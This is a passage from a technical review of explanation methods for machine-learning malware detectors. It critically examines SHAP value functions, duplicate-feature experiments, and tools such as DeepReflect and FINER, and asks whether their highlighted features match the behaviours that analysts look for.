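The interventional rule correctly gives R no credit, but it pairs the file's R with the entropy of other files, and some of those pairs may be very rare. Rare pairs do no harm here because the detector ignores R, but they can when a detector uses several features that depend on each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feature that is the product of two others. If SHAP replaces the product but keeps the two factors, the model receives a contradictory input, and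 its training did not determine how it should respond.

In the newest EMBER format, one feature is the gap between two others, the build date and the signing date. If SHAP takes the gap from another file but keeps both dates, the three numbers no longer agree, and no real program could have produced them.

### Four lemmas

Mohseni and colleagues apply these objections to PE features, many of which change together when someone packs a program. Their first lemma concerns interventional SHAP, and the other three concern conditional SHAP.

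**Lemma 1 (unrealistic combinations).** Let $X_C$ be the known groups of features and $X_{\bar C}$ the missing ones. Interventional SHAP draws the two parts from different files, so its combinations follow $P(X_C)P(X_{\bar C})$, while real files follow the joint distribution $P(X_C, X_{\bar C})$. The mutual information between the two parts measures how far apart these distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. If the two parts are dependent, SHAP therefore queries the detector on combinations that are distributed differently from real files.

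The paper also says that no real executable would exhibit these combinations, but the lemma doesn't prove this. For example, if 40% of packed programs and 20% of unpacked ones lack a signature, packing and signatures are dependent, but packed and unpacked programs both occur with and without signatures. Mixing feature values from different files therefore only changes how common each combination is.

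**Lemma 2: dilution.** Suppose $m$ features all reveal the same hidden factor, such as which packer someone used, and each of them is enough to identify it. The detector uses only the first feature, $R_1$, and outputs $g(R_1)$. The credit under the conditional rule follows in four steps:

1. With no features known, the expected output is the average, $\mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]$.
2. Any one of the features reveals the hidden factor, and with it $R_1$. The expected output is then the file's actual score, $g(r_1)$.
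3. Further features add nothing, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference.
4. Each feature comes first in $1/m$ of the possible orders.

Every feature therefore gets

$$\phi_j = \frac{g(r_1) - \mathbb{E}[g(R_1)]}{m}, \qquad j = 1, \ldots, m.$$

In the entropy example, SHAP divides a total credit of 0.5. If the feature list includes one perfect substitute for entropy, the two features get 0.25 each. With nine perfect substitutes, each of the ten features gets 0.05, so the nine that the detector ignores get 90% of the credit.

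**Lemma 3: proxy credit.** The substitute doesn't have to be perfect. If the detector uses only a feature $B$, and $R$ is the only other feature, then

$$\phi_R = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr).$$

R gets credit whenever knowing it changes the expected output, as in the worked example. For some files, an imperfect substitute gets more credit than a perfect one, although Mohseni and colleagues call a perfect substitute the worst case. Suppose a detector that can output intermediate values gives a file 0.6, and its average output is 0.5 over all files and 0.9 over files with the same R. A perfect substitute for entropy would get 0.05. R, which is an imperfect substitute, gets 0.2 and entropy gets −0.1, so the only feature the detector uses appears to have lowered the score.

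By Lemma 4, changing the dataset can reverse the sign of R's credit even if the detector stays the same. The same formula makes the credit positive if files with the same value of R receive above-average scores, and negative if their scores are below average. The second row of the table shows such a reversal.

### Testing the lemmas on three datasets

Mohseni and colleagues trained two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, on three datasets with five random seeds.

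| Dataset | LightGBM AUC | XGBoost AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| EMBER-2024 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| BODMAS | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Mohseni and colleagues describe all six detectors as strong, to rule out a poor model as the cause of odd explanations. But their EMBER-2024 detectors are much weaker than the PE model that Joyce and colleagues published with the dataset, which reached an AUC of 0.9982. The LightGBM detector scores a random benign file above a random malicious one 3.6% of the time, about 20 times as often as the published model does. Mohseni and colleagues limited the features to common static ones, which may be part of the reason. This doesn't affect the copied-feature test, which uses only EMBER-2018.

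In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the average absolute correlation between feature groups is highest among the byte histogram, byte entropy and strings, and lower between these three and the section and header groups. The three are more strongly correlated in BODMAS than in EMBER-2018. These correlations are good evidence that the groups are not independent, but they don't show how much the dependence changes any SHAP value.

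For EMBER-2024, Mohseni and colleagues used a different measure, interaction information, which is how much information two feature groups provide together beyond what each provides separately. The highest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the data directories, header, signature and imports. They take this as a second kind of dependence, one that undermines interventional SHAP.

However, two groups can have high interaction information and still be independent. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent, each is yes half the time, and a file is malicious exactly when they differ. Neither feature alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. All four combinations are equally common, so replacing one feature's value with the value from another file never creates an unusual input. The signing dates show that the EMBER-2024 groups are almost certainly dependent, but the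 interaction information doesn't establish this.

The third experiment tested Lemma 2, which predicts that features lose 50% of their SHAP credit when each has one copy. The researchers added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018 and measured how much credit the originals kept. For LightGBM and 20 features, each copied once, the originals' total fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%. The copies got 2.262.

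They then increased the number of copies per feature group from 0 to 100. With LightGBM, the original features' loss of credit settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. With XGBoost, the loss was erratic, with a mean of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. The originals in some groups lost more than 80% of their credit, while those in others briefly gained credit. Accuracy stayed the same throughout.

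### Did the detector really stay fixed?

Mohseni and colleagues seem to have retrained the detectors after adding copies of features, although they say they held the detectors fixed, which would mean that only the explanation could have changed. They explain the LightGBM curve by saying that additional copies "enter few or no splits", and the XGBoost results by how the software chooses between identical features when it picks a split. A tree gets its splits during training, so if any copies entered splits, the researchers must have trained a new detector after adding them.

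A detector retrained on data that includes copies of features may really use the copies. Splitting on a feature or on its exact copy separates the training files equally well, so the training software has to break the tie. Suppose the copied feature is entropy, and half of the trees that use it split on the original and half on the copy. The original is then used in half as many trees as before, and SHAP is right to give it half the credit. The predictions hardly change because the two columns are identical in every file.

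This would explain the 49.5% without relying on Lemma 2, which is about copies the detector doesn't use. It would also explain why XGBoost's results are erratic, since small changes in the feature list can change how XGBoost breaks ties.

The results with more copies also fit poorly with the lemma. If a feature has 100 copies, conditional SHAP should give them 99% of its credit, but with LightGBM the feature lost less than 50%. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the model in effect uses only two versions of each feature, but that wouldn't explain the gap, because conditional SHAP credits copies whether or not the model splits on them. If the experiment instead copied many different features once each, the lemma would predict a loss of about 50% however many copies there were, and their explanation would be unnecessary.

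The paper doesn't state which value function produced these SHAP values. TreeSHAP is the usual method for such detectors, and neither of its settings would credit a copy that appears in no tree. Retraining is therefore by far the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from the text. The training code that Mohseni and colleagues link to should show whether they retrained the model.

A cleaner test would separate the two effects. To test the lemma, researchers could leave the detector unchanged, add copies that it never receives, and compute SHAP values with an explicit model of the conditional distribution. To check whether a retrained detector uses a copy, they could change only the copy's value and see whether the score changes.

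The experiment still suggests that two companies could train equally accurate detectors on overlapping features and get very different SHAP rankings. The rankings would differ because the trees in each detector came to rely on different features from a near-equivalent group, not because SHAP credited a feature that the model ignores.

### What TreeSHAP does with an unused feature

Whether R gets credit depends on a software setting. According to the SHAP package's documentation, TreeSHAP uses the interventional rule if the analyst supplies background data, and otherwise uses the training counts in the trees. Leaving out that one argument can therefore switch the rule without the analyst noticing.

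Papers disagree on what to call the second setting. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but say it can't credit variables absent from the model, because the trees contain no information about them. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) objects that this setting implicitly treats the feature at each split as independent of the rest. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports an email in which Scott Lundberg, who helped develop the method, described the assumed distribution as the one "generated by the tree".

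In the worked example, R gets zero credit if the tree contains only the entropy test. But another tree can compute the same function with a useless extra test. It first checks whether zero bytes are rare, then tests the entropy on both branches, with the same outputs on each. Suppose half of the training files go down each branch, and 90% of those on the "rare" branch and 10% of the others have high entropy. The stored counts then give an expected output of 0.9 when only R is known, and R gets a credit of 0.2, the same as under the conditional rule.

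*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) uses a similar example to prove that this setting violates implementation invariance.

| Method | Where missing values come from | Can R get credit in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Background files | No, apart from sampling error |
| TreeSHAP with background data | Background files | No |
| TreeSHAP without background data | Training counts in the trees | Only if a tree splits on R |
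| Full conditional SHAP | A model of how the features depend on each other | Yes |

Lemmas 2 to 4 describe the last row. Raff and Kapoor used TreeSHAP for their timestamp model and Warnecke and colleagues used KernelSHAP, so the lemmas don't directly discredit either study's SHAP values. They show what could go wrong if someone replaced these methods with a more faithful estimate of the conditional rule.

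Such an estimate would also be hard to make, because in theory it needs a separate distribution for every group of known features. Averaging over the training files that match the known values exactly is simpler, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when values rarely repeat. If each of a file's feature values is unique in the training data, any single feature identifies the file, and all features get equal credit. Many EMBER features, such as entropies and histogram shares, are continuous numbers that rarely repeat exactly.

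### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a property of an object in the world from the number that someone enters into the model. In the world, high entropy may go together with few zero bytes. But if an analyst changes only the entropy value in a feature vector, the histogram value stays where it is. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore

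$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the interventional value function. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes malware or packing, only the fact that a model's inputs determine its output.

They also tested both rules on linear models, where they could calculate each feature's contribution. In one test, they repeatedly drew four of 561 smartphone sensor features and used three to predict the fourth. Interventional SHAP had smaller errors. But they defined the correct contribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is the interventional SHAP value for a linear model, so the test illustrates their position but doesn't independently support it.

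Sundararajan and Najmi trace the problem to a confusion between the value function $v$ and the model $f$. Shapley's conditions guarantee that a feature gets no credit if it adds nothing to $v$, but an analyst wants that guarantee for $f$. The conditional rule builds relationships in the data into $v$, so a feature can affect $v$ without affecting $f$. In their example, a linear model predicts the progress of diabetes in 442 patients. It uses only three of the ten available measurements, but conditional SHAP also credits the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the single-reference version, which always gives an unused feature zero credit.

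They also report that conditional credits for a sum of models need not equal the sum of the credits for each model. This would matter for boosted trees, whose score is a sum over trees. However, the discrepancy in their example comes from changing which features take part, not from the conditional rule alone. At the point $(5,5)$, they count only $y$ for the function $y^2$ and only $x$ for the function $x$, which gives $y$ credits of 22.5 and 0. For the sum of the functions, they count both features, and $y$ gets 13.25. If both features take part every time, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25.

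The argument for the conditional rule is that it serves a different purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each rule suits some applications, and they give one example for each.

In the first case, a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and changed up to ten of them to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. As with Janzing and colleagues' test, this result follows partly from the setup, because the model is linear in the log-odds, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly the credit that interventional SHAP gives it.

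In the second example, biologists want to know which genes affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it also credited correlated genes that the model had left out. Interventional SHAP improved when they instead trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

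A malware researcher may want to know whether a detector uses the checksum, which calls for an explanation that is true to the model. Another may want to know which properties of files go with malware. That question is more about the data than the particular detector, and what Mohseni and colleagues call failures of conditional SHAP may be useful results for answering it.

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that was removed from the model's input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave the index credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. It could likewise give credit to the build date that Raff and Kapoor removed from their model's input, which would alert them that other features reveal the date. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation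 analysis could also find such features.

Kumar and colleagues are less willing to accept that each rule suits some uses. They call the choice between the rules a catch-22 because the conditional rule requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, while the interventional rule depends on how the detector reacts to inputs unlike its training data.

They also find problems even when the features are independent. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same credit, however large its value. For values of 1 and 10, the product is 10 and each feature gets 5. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) likewise proves that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. These are existence proofs and don't show how often this happens with malware detectors.

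Practitioners also disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional rule for risk management, because the interventional rule can give implausibly large credits to strongly correlated features. How clear readers find a version is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third version as the clearest, although it fills in each missing feature separately and so creates even more unrealistic combinations.

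Interventional SHAP is better than conditional SHAP for auditing what a detector uses, because it gives exactly zero to a feature that can't change the score. Conditional SHAP can't distinguish such a feature from one the detector depends on. A nonzero interventional value still needs a check on real files, since it may partly come from feature combinations that don't occur in them.

### What to state beside a SHAP plot

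Mohseni and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a limited diagnostic, and that using it requires a stated data distribution and a check by someone who knows the domain. The table uses invented entries to show how an analyst could turn these requirements into notes printed beside a plot.

| Item | Example of a note | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Raw score in log-odds | A credit of 0.5 means something else in units of probability |
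| Rule | TreeSHAP, interventional | Decides whether related features can share credit |
| Background | 1,000 random benign training files from 2024 | Defines what the file is being compared with |
| Players | 2,381 separate features | Adding or merging features changes the credits |
| Related features | Entropy strongly correlated with two histogram entries | Warns that the detector could use any of the three |
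| Retraining | Same top five features in four of five training runs | Shows whether the ranking belongs to one model |

The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background files, but the choice of files matters as much as the number. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading SHAP values as explaining why the model gave this output and not another. In the worked example, the other output is the average of 0.5, which no file ever gets because the detector outputs only 0 or 1. A background of benign files makes the comparison easier to understand, because the credits then explain why this file scored higher than benign programs do on average.

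The notes should also include the package version. Version 0.47 introduced the automatic choice between the two TreeSHAP rules, so an older script may have used a different default.

### When grouping features helps

Grouping features helps most when several of them carry nearly the same information and the analyst doesn't need to tell them apart. The grouping has to happen before the calculation, with the whole group treated as one player, because adding up the features' separate credits afterwards can give a different result, as Kumar and colleagues show in their analysis of redundant features.

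For the earlier detector that uses high entropy and a missing signature, the table shows what happens under the conditional rule if someone adds an exact copy of the entropy feature.

| Players | Entropy | Copy | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and signature | 0.50 | – | 0.20 |
| Entropy, copy and signature | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Entropy with its copy, and signature | 0.50 together | – | 0.20 |

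When entropy, its copy and the signature are three separate players, the signature seems as important as entropy. The credits of entropy and its copy add up to 0.467, not the original 0.50, because the copy has also changed the signature's credit. Treating entropy and its copy as one player restores the original values. This would also remove the effect that Mohseni and colleagues found with LightGBM, provided the retrained detector computes the same scores, because the pair's credit doesn't depend on which of the two columns the trees split on.

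Under the interventional rule, grouping features also keeps the values within each group consistent, because SHAP takes them all from the same file. If the build date, the signing date and the gap between them form one group, SHAP never combines a gap with dates from another file. With ten groups, there are only 1,024 combinations, few enough to calculate the SHAP values exactly.

The usual EMBER groups may not be the right ones. The byte histogram, byte entropy and strings are separate groups, but they are strongly correlated, which is a reason to merge them. The dates in the signature example are also split across groups, since the build date is in the COFF header. Chen and colleagues suggest a more ambitious solution: re-expressing the inputs as independent factors. The two rules would then agree, but nobody has yet shown how to do this for PE features, and a factor that mixes entropy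 with section sizes might be harder to interpret than either.

A group's credit doesn't show which of its features the detector uses. If SHAP treats the whole header as one player, a large credit could come from the checksum, the linker version or the processor type. An analyst who suspects the checksum would have to keep it as a separate player or test it by editing files.

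## Do the highlighted features match the behaviour that analysts look for?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the detector computes, and plausible if it matches what a human expert considers relevant. It can be one without the other. Plausibility matters in practice because a malware analyst usually wants to know where a program steals passwords or contacts its operator.

Suppose a detector flags every unsigned file and ignores everything else, and it receives an unsigned keylogger, a program that records what a user types. A faithful explanation attributes the detection entirely to the missing signature. An analyst will find this implausible because many harmless programs are unsigned, but the detector is at fault. Another explanation method might highlight the import of GetAsyncKeyState, a Windows function that reports whether a key is down. That explanation looks convincing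 and may lead the analyst to the right code, but it is unfaithful because removing the import wouldn't change the detector's score.

Comparing explanations with expert evidence tests the detector and the explanation method together. If the highlighted parts don't match what the experts found, either could be at fault.

### From a function name to a behaviour

An imported function is only a hint of what a program does. Games also call GetAsyncKeyState, and the import list doesn't show whether a program stores the keystrokes or sends them anywhere. Downing, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem with the Windows registry in *DeepReflect*. Malware can change a registry key for many reasons, and when the researchers couldn't tell which one applied, they had to use a loose label.

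The hint can also be missing, as in one test program whose keylogging function looks up the Windows functions it needs at run time. As a result, capa, a tool that searches for behaviours with hand-written rules, missed the keylogging function.

*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) points out that attribution can't restore information that feature extraction has removed, such as the names that EMBER hashes. Features that keep more detail can be too fine-grained to interpret. When He and colleagues used LIME to explain an Android detector's verdict, the ten highest-ranked instructions were scattered through a sequence of 28,245 and gave an analyst little idea of what the app did. Some researchers connect highlighted features to behaviour by hand. Coull and Gardner disassembled highlighted bytes, and Warnecke and colleagues traced instruction patterns to malware families. DeepReflect and FINER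 instead rank whole functions, the named or numbered blocks of code that make up a program.

Neither tool can do this on packed files, where an explanation can point to little more than the unpacking routine, the entropy and the metadata. Downing and colleagues ran all their files through an unpacking tool, which produced output for 75% of the malware and 58% of the benign files. After further filtering, 57% of the malware and 39% of the benign files remained. Their results therefore don't cover malware that the tool could not unpack. In contrast, He and colleagues assume that existing tools have solved the problem of unpacking.

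### DeepReflect and the source code of three programs

DeepReflect looks for malicious functions without explaining any detector. It splits a program into basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions that end in a jump or a similar transfer of control. It describes each block with 18 numbers, such as counts of arithmetic instructions and calls to network functions. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns only from benign programs. It makes large errors when reconstructing blocks unlike those it learned from, and DeepReflect highlights the functions that contain these blocks.

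Downing and colleagues created reference labels for three malicious programs whose source code they had: the botnet program rbot and the banking malware Pegasus and Carbanak. They identified the malicious functions in the source code and located them in the compiled files by matching strings and system calls. They couldn't locate 14% to 30% of these functions, depending on the program, and counted them as benign.

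The paper's main result compares DeepReflect, which detects 80% of malicious components, with capa, which detects 43%. Downing and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each program so that DeepReflect would reach 80%, so the more useful measure is how many benign functions it highlights at those thresholds. For their later experiments, they chose a stricter threshold, aiming for false alarms on about 5% of benign functions. The table shows the results on the same three programs.

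| Program | Malicious functions | Malicious functions highlighted | Benign functions highlighted | Malicious share of highlighted functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rbot | 92 of 440 | 39 | 23 | 63% |
| Pegasus | 49 of 536 | 22 | 80 | 22% |
| Carbanak | 56 of 2,236 | 8 | 69 | 10% |
| Total | 197 of 3,212 | 69 | 172 | 29% |

At this threshold, 29% of the functions that DeepReflect highlights are malicious, compared with 6% of functions picked at random. This helps, but an analyst who read only the highlighted functions would miss about two thirds of the malicious ones, including rbot's function for taking screenshots.

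Downing and colleagues also corrected some labels during the study, after they examined apparent false alarms in Pegasus and found that some of the functions were malicious. The corrections may well be right, but checking a tool's false alarms more closely than its other results tends to improve its score.

In a separate test, five analysts with two to seven years of experience labelled functions that DeepReflect had highlighted in real malware. They used categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of the 119 functions with consistent labels, 60.5% were malicious and 39.4% benign. The sample came from the 25 largest malware families, so the proportion could differ for rarer malware.

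*基于二进制重构的恶意函数异常检测方法* (田, 彭 and colleagues, 2024) reports that MalMiner, a later tool of the same kind, finds 80.1% of malicious functions, the same as DeepReflect, with a false-alarm rate 15.8 percentage points lower. If both tools were tested on the same functions, the false-alarm rates calculated from their reported accuracies are about 15% for MalMiner and 31% for DeepReflect. Roughly seven in ten of the functions MalMiner highlights would then still be benign. capa found about 69% of the malicious functions in this comparison but 43% in the earlier one, so results depend heavily on the files, the labels or the version of the rules.

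### What the comparison with SHAP measures

Downing and colleagues also trained a neural network to classify files and used SHAP to rank their functions. Among the 100 highest-ranked functions, SHAP's precision was 0.487 on rbot, 0.138 on Pegasus and 0.01 on Carbanak. DeepReflect's precision was 0.629, 0.229 and 0.111, respectively.

This is good evidence that DeepReflect was better at finding malicious code in these three programs, but weak evidence about SHAP as an explanation method. The classifier that SHAP explained had only 83.9% accuracy on test files, and it used different features from DeepReflect after training on DeepReflect's features had failed. If the classifier relied on compiler habits, even a perfectly faithful explanation would have highlighted harmless functions and scored badly. A deletion test on the classifier could have shown whether it relied on them.

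### FINER changes the detector as well as the explanation

He and colleagues try to make explanations more useful by changing both the detector and the explanation method. First, they retrain the detector on altered copies of its training files. They replace the regions of a malicious file that a gradient method ranks highest with material from benign files, and train the detector to call the result benign. They also make a copy that keeps those regions and replaces the rest, and train the detector to call it malicious. Altered copies of benign files that the detector had wrongly flagged keep their benign label.

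Second, FINER adds up the attributions within each function and combines several explanation methods. For each file, it gives more weight to methods whose top-ranked functions lower the malware score more when replaced.

He and colleagues compared the rankings with expert labels for the same three malicious programs, which consist of 13 files. The AUC here is calculated from the ranks of functions instead of the scores of files, and guessing would give 0.5. The averages below weight every file equally.

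| Method | Average AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the earlier classifier | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| DeepReflect | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| FINER | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

FINER's advantage is large. In one Pegasus file that steals Windows passwords, the two functions FINER ranks highest contain the main logic for decrypting and copying the passwords. But the sample is only 13 files, and three of them have just one malicious function, so the AUC for each of those three depends on a single rank.

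One of those results also contradicts the text. In a Carbanak file with 107 functions, FINER ranked the malicious function 11th and DeepReflect ranked it 41st, yet the table gives DeepReflect the higher AUC, 0.957 against 0.906. Rank 41 corresponds to an AUC of 0.623, which the table lists for DeepReflect on the neighbouring file. The two entries may be swapped, which wouldn't affect the average.

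They also measured faithfulness by replacing the 25 functions that integrated gradients ranked highest in each malicious Windows file. This lowered the average malware score by 0.10 before retraining and by 0.19 afterwards. The retraining rewards the detector for reacting to such replacements, so some improvement was to be expected. If integrated gradients initially picks out harmless start-up code, retraining could teach the detector to rely more on that code. The expert labels are therefore the more convincing test.

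FINER's explanations describe the retrained detector, so a company that keeps its old one can't use them to find out why that detector flagged a file. Retraining raised the Windows detector's accuracy from 88.8% to 90.4%.

### A plausible feature used for the wrong reason

Expert labels for malicious functions are rare, but some other facts for checking explanations are easy to get, such as the dates on which Google added features to Android or withdrew them. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) used these dates in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* to investigate why published Android detectors so often reach 99% accuracy. They suspected that many studies combine old malware with new benign apps.

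The dataset contains 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from 2010 to 2020, and the detectors were trained on equal numbers of each. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier with DREBIN features.

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
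| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

One of the leading signs of malware in the last row was a call to getDeviceId, which reads a phone's unique identifier. The call is a plausible clue because malware can use the identifier to track a victim, and earlier studies had also listed it as a key feature. But Android discouraged the call from 2017 onwards, so newer apps, both malicious and benign, use it less. When Liu and colleagues reversed the dates, the call counted slightly towards a benign classification.

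An advertising component introduced in 2013 followed the opposite pattern, serving as strong evidence of a benign app when the benign apps were new and of malware when the malware was new.

The clearest test was to train a detector on malware and benign apps from different periods, then test it with the periods swapped. Accuracy fell to 14% for the detector trained on old malware and to 10% for the one trained on new malware. Random guessing would give 50%, so the detectors were mostly using an app's age to classify it.

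The counts of withdrawn and newly added features are less conclusive by themselves. In the dataset with old malware and new benign apps, 84% of malicious apps had a withdrawn feature among their ten most important ones, but so did 83% in the dataset with matching dates. The share of benign apps with a newly added feature in the top ten differed more, at 90% in the first dataset and 49% in the second.

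The explanation was faithful because the classifier is linear, and getDeviceId was also a plausible feature. An analyst could still have wrongly concluded that the detector had learned to recognise spying. Liu and colleagues had to change the data to find the real reason.

### Scoring an explanation against known behaviours

Alharbi and Syed propose an automatic check of plausibility for Windows files. Two people independently assign behaviours to those EMBER features that have a behavioural meaning, using MITRE ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog, a similar list specific to malware. For each file $i$, the most important features then imply a set of behaviours, $T_i^{\text{map}}$. The check compares it with a reference set for the same file, $T_i^{\text{ref}}$, using the Dice coefficient:

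$$C_i = \frac{2\,|T_i^{\text{map}} \cap T_i^{\text{ref}}|}{|T_i^{\text{map}}| + |T_i^{\text{ref}}|}.$$

Suppose an explanation of one file lists these five features:

| Feature | Behaviour it implies |
|---|---|
| Import of CreateServiceA | Installing a Windows service |
| Import of InternetOpenUrlA | Communicating over the web |
| Import of GetAsyncKeyState | Recording keystrokes |
| Zero checksum | None |
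| Missing signature | None |

If the reference set contains installing a service, recording keystrokes, taking screenshots and encrypting files, it includes two of the three behaviours that the explanation implies, which gives a precision of 0.67. The explanation covers two of the four reference behaviours, which gives a recall of 0.5. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2 \times 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57$.

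The score doesn't depend on the size of each attribution. If the zero checksum had 95% of the credit and the three imports shared the rest, the score would still be 0.57. A detector that relies mainly on metadata could therefore score well if a few informative imports were on the list. Weighting each behaviour by its feature's credit would reduce this problem.

Leaving out files whose top features imply no behaviour also raises the average score, because their explanations are the least plausible. Alharbi and Syed plan to report how many files this affects.

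The reference sets also have weaknesses. capa produced the sets, which come with EMBER2024, so they can omit behaviour that a program hides from static analysis. The two people who assign behaviours to features will also consult capa's rules, so both sides of the comparison partly share a source. Alharbi and Syed treat the reference sets as imperfect and state that agreement indicates plausibility, not correctness.

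Their paper, from November 2026, is still only a protocol. As a control, they plan to shuffle the links between features and behaviours, because common behaviours will sometimes match by chance. They will also test whether the score is higher for files that the detector classified correctly. If it is, analysts could treat a low score as a reason to check the verdict. They will repeat the comparison with different explanation methods and with random attributions.

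A related study by Guldemir and colleagues (2026) compared the ATT&CK profiles of groups of Windows files rather than individual explanations. The profiles differed more clearly for some malware families than for others.

### Do explanations help analysts work?

These studies report analysts' opinions and counts of functions, but none measured whether analysts decide faster or more accurately with attributions.

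Downing and colleagues report that DeepReflect reduces the number of functions an analyst has to examine by 85% on average. This assumes that the analyst can safely skip the other functions, but at the same threshold the tool missed most of the malicious functions in the three test programs. The highlighted functions are also longer, averaging 96 basic blocks, compared with 17 for all functions. On these averages, an analyst would still have to read about a fifth of the blocks. That figure is rough, because the paper reports more blocks for the largest highlighted function than for the largest function overall, which is impossible.

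He and colleagues asked five experienced analysts, who all considered highlighted functions more useful than highlighted instructions. The analysts then examined Windows malware files, which had 71 functions on average and would take about 26 minutes each to analyse, and chose between explanations from FINER and DeepReflect. They preferred FINER's every time and gave it an average rating of 4 out of 5. Analysts said it could save more than 70% of the manual work for some files.

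The time saved is an estimate, since nobody timed the same task with and without the explanation. The analysts also suggested showing how the highlighted functions connect, which a ranked list leaves out.

Experts interviewed by Bhusal and colleagues were less positive. The researchers studied malware, system logs and adversarial images, and concluded that existing explanation methods have very poor usability and don't fit well with what experts know. The two results are compatible, because FINER was designed around the units malware analysts work with, while most of the methods Bhusal and colleagues examined rank individual input features.

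He et al. acknowledge that they have not yet systematically evaluated their work with people, partly because labelling takes a lot of expert time. Alharbi and Syed plan to ask experts to rate their output only if they get ethics approval, and these ratings wouldn't measure speed or accuracy.

A direct test would give analysts comparable files, each with a real explanation, a random one or none, and record their time and errors. The random explanations are needed because any highlighted list might help people work faster by giving them a place to start. The test should also include files that the detector got wrong, because a plausible explanation could lead an analyst to accept a wrong verdict.
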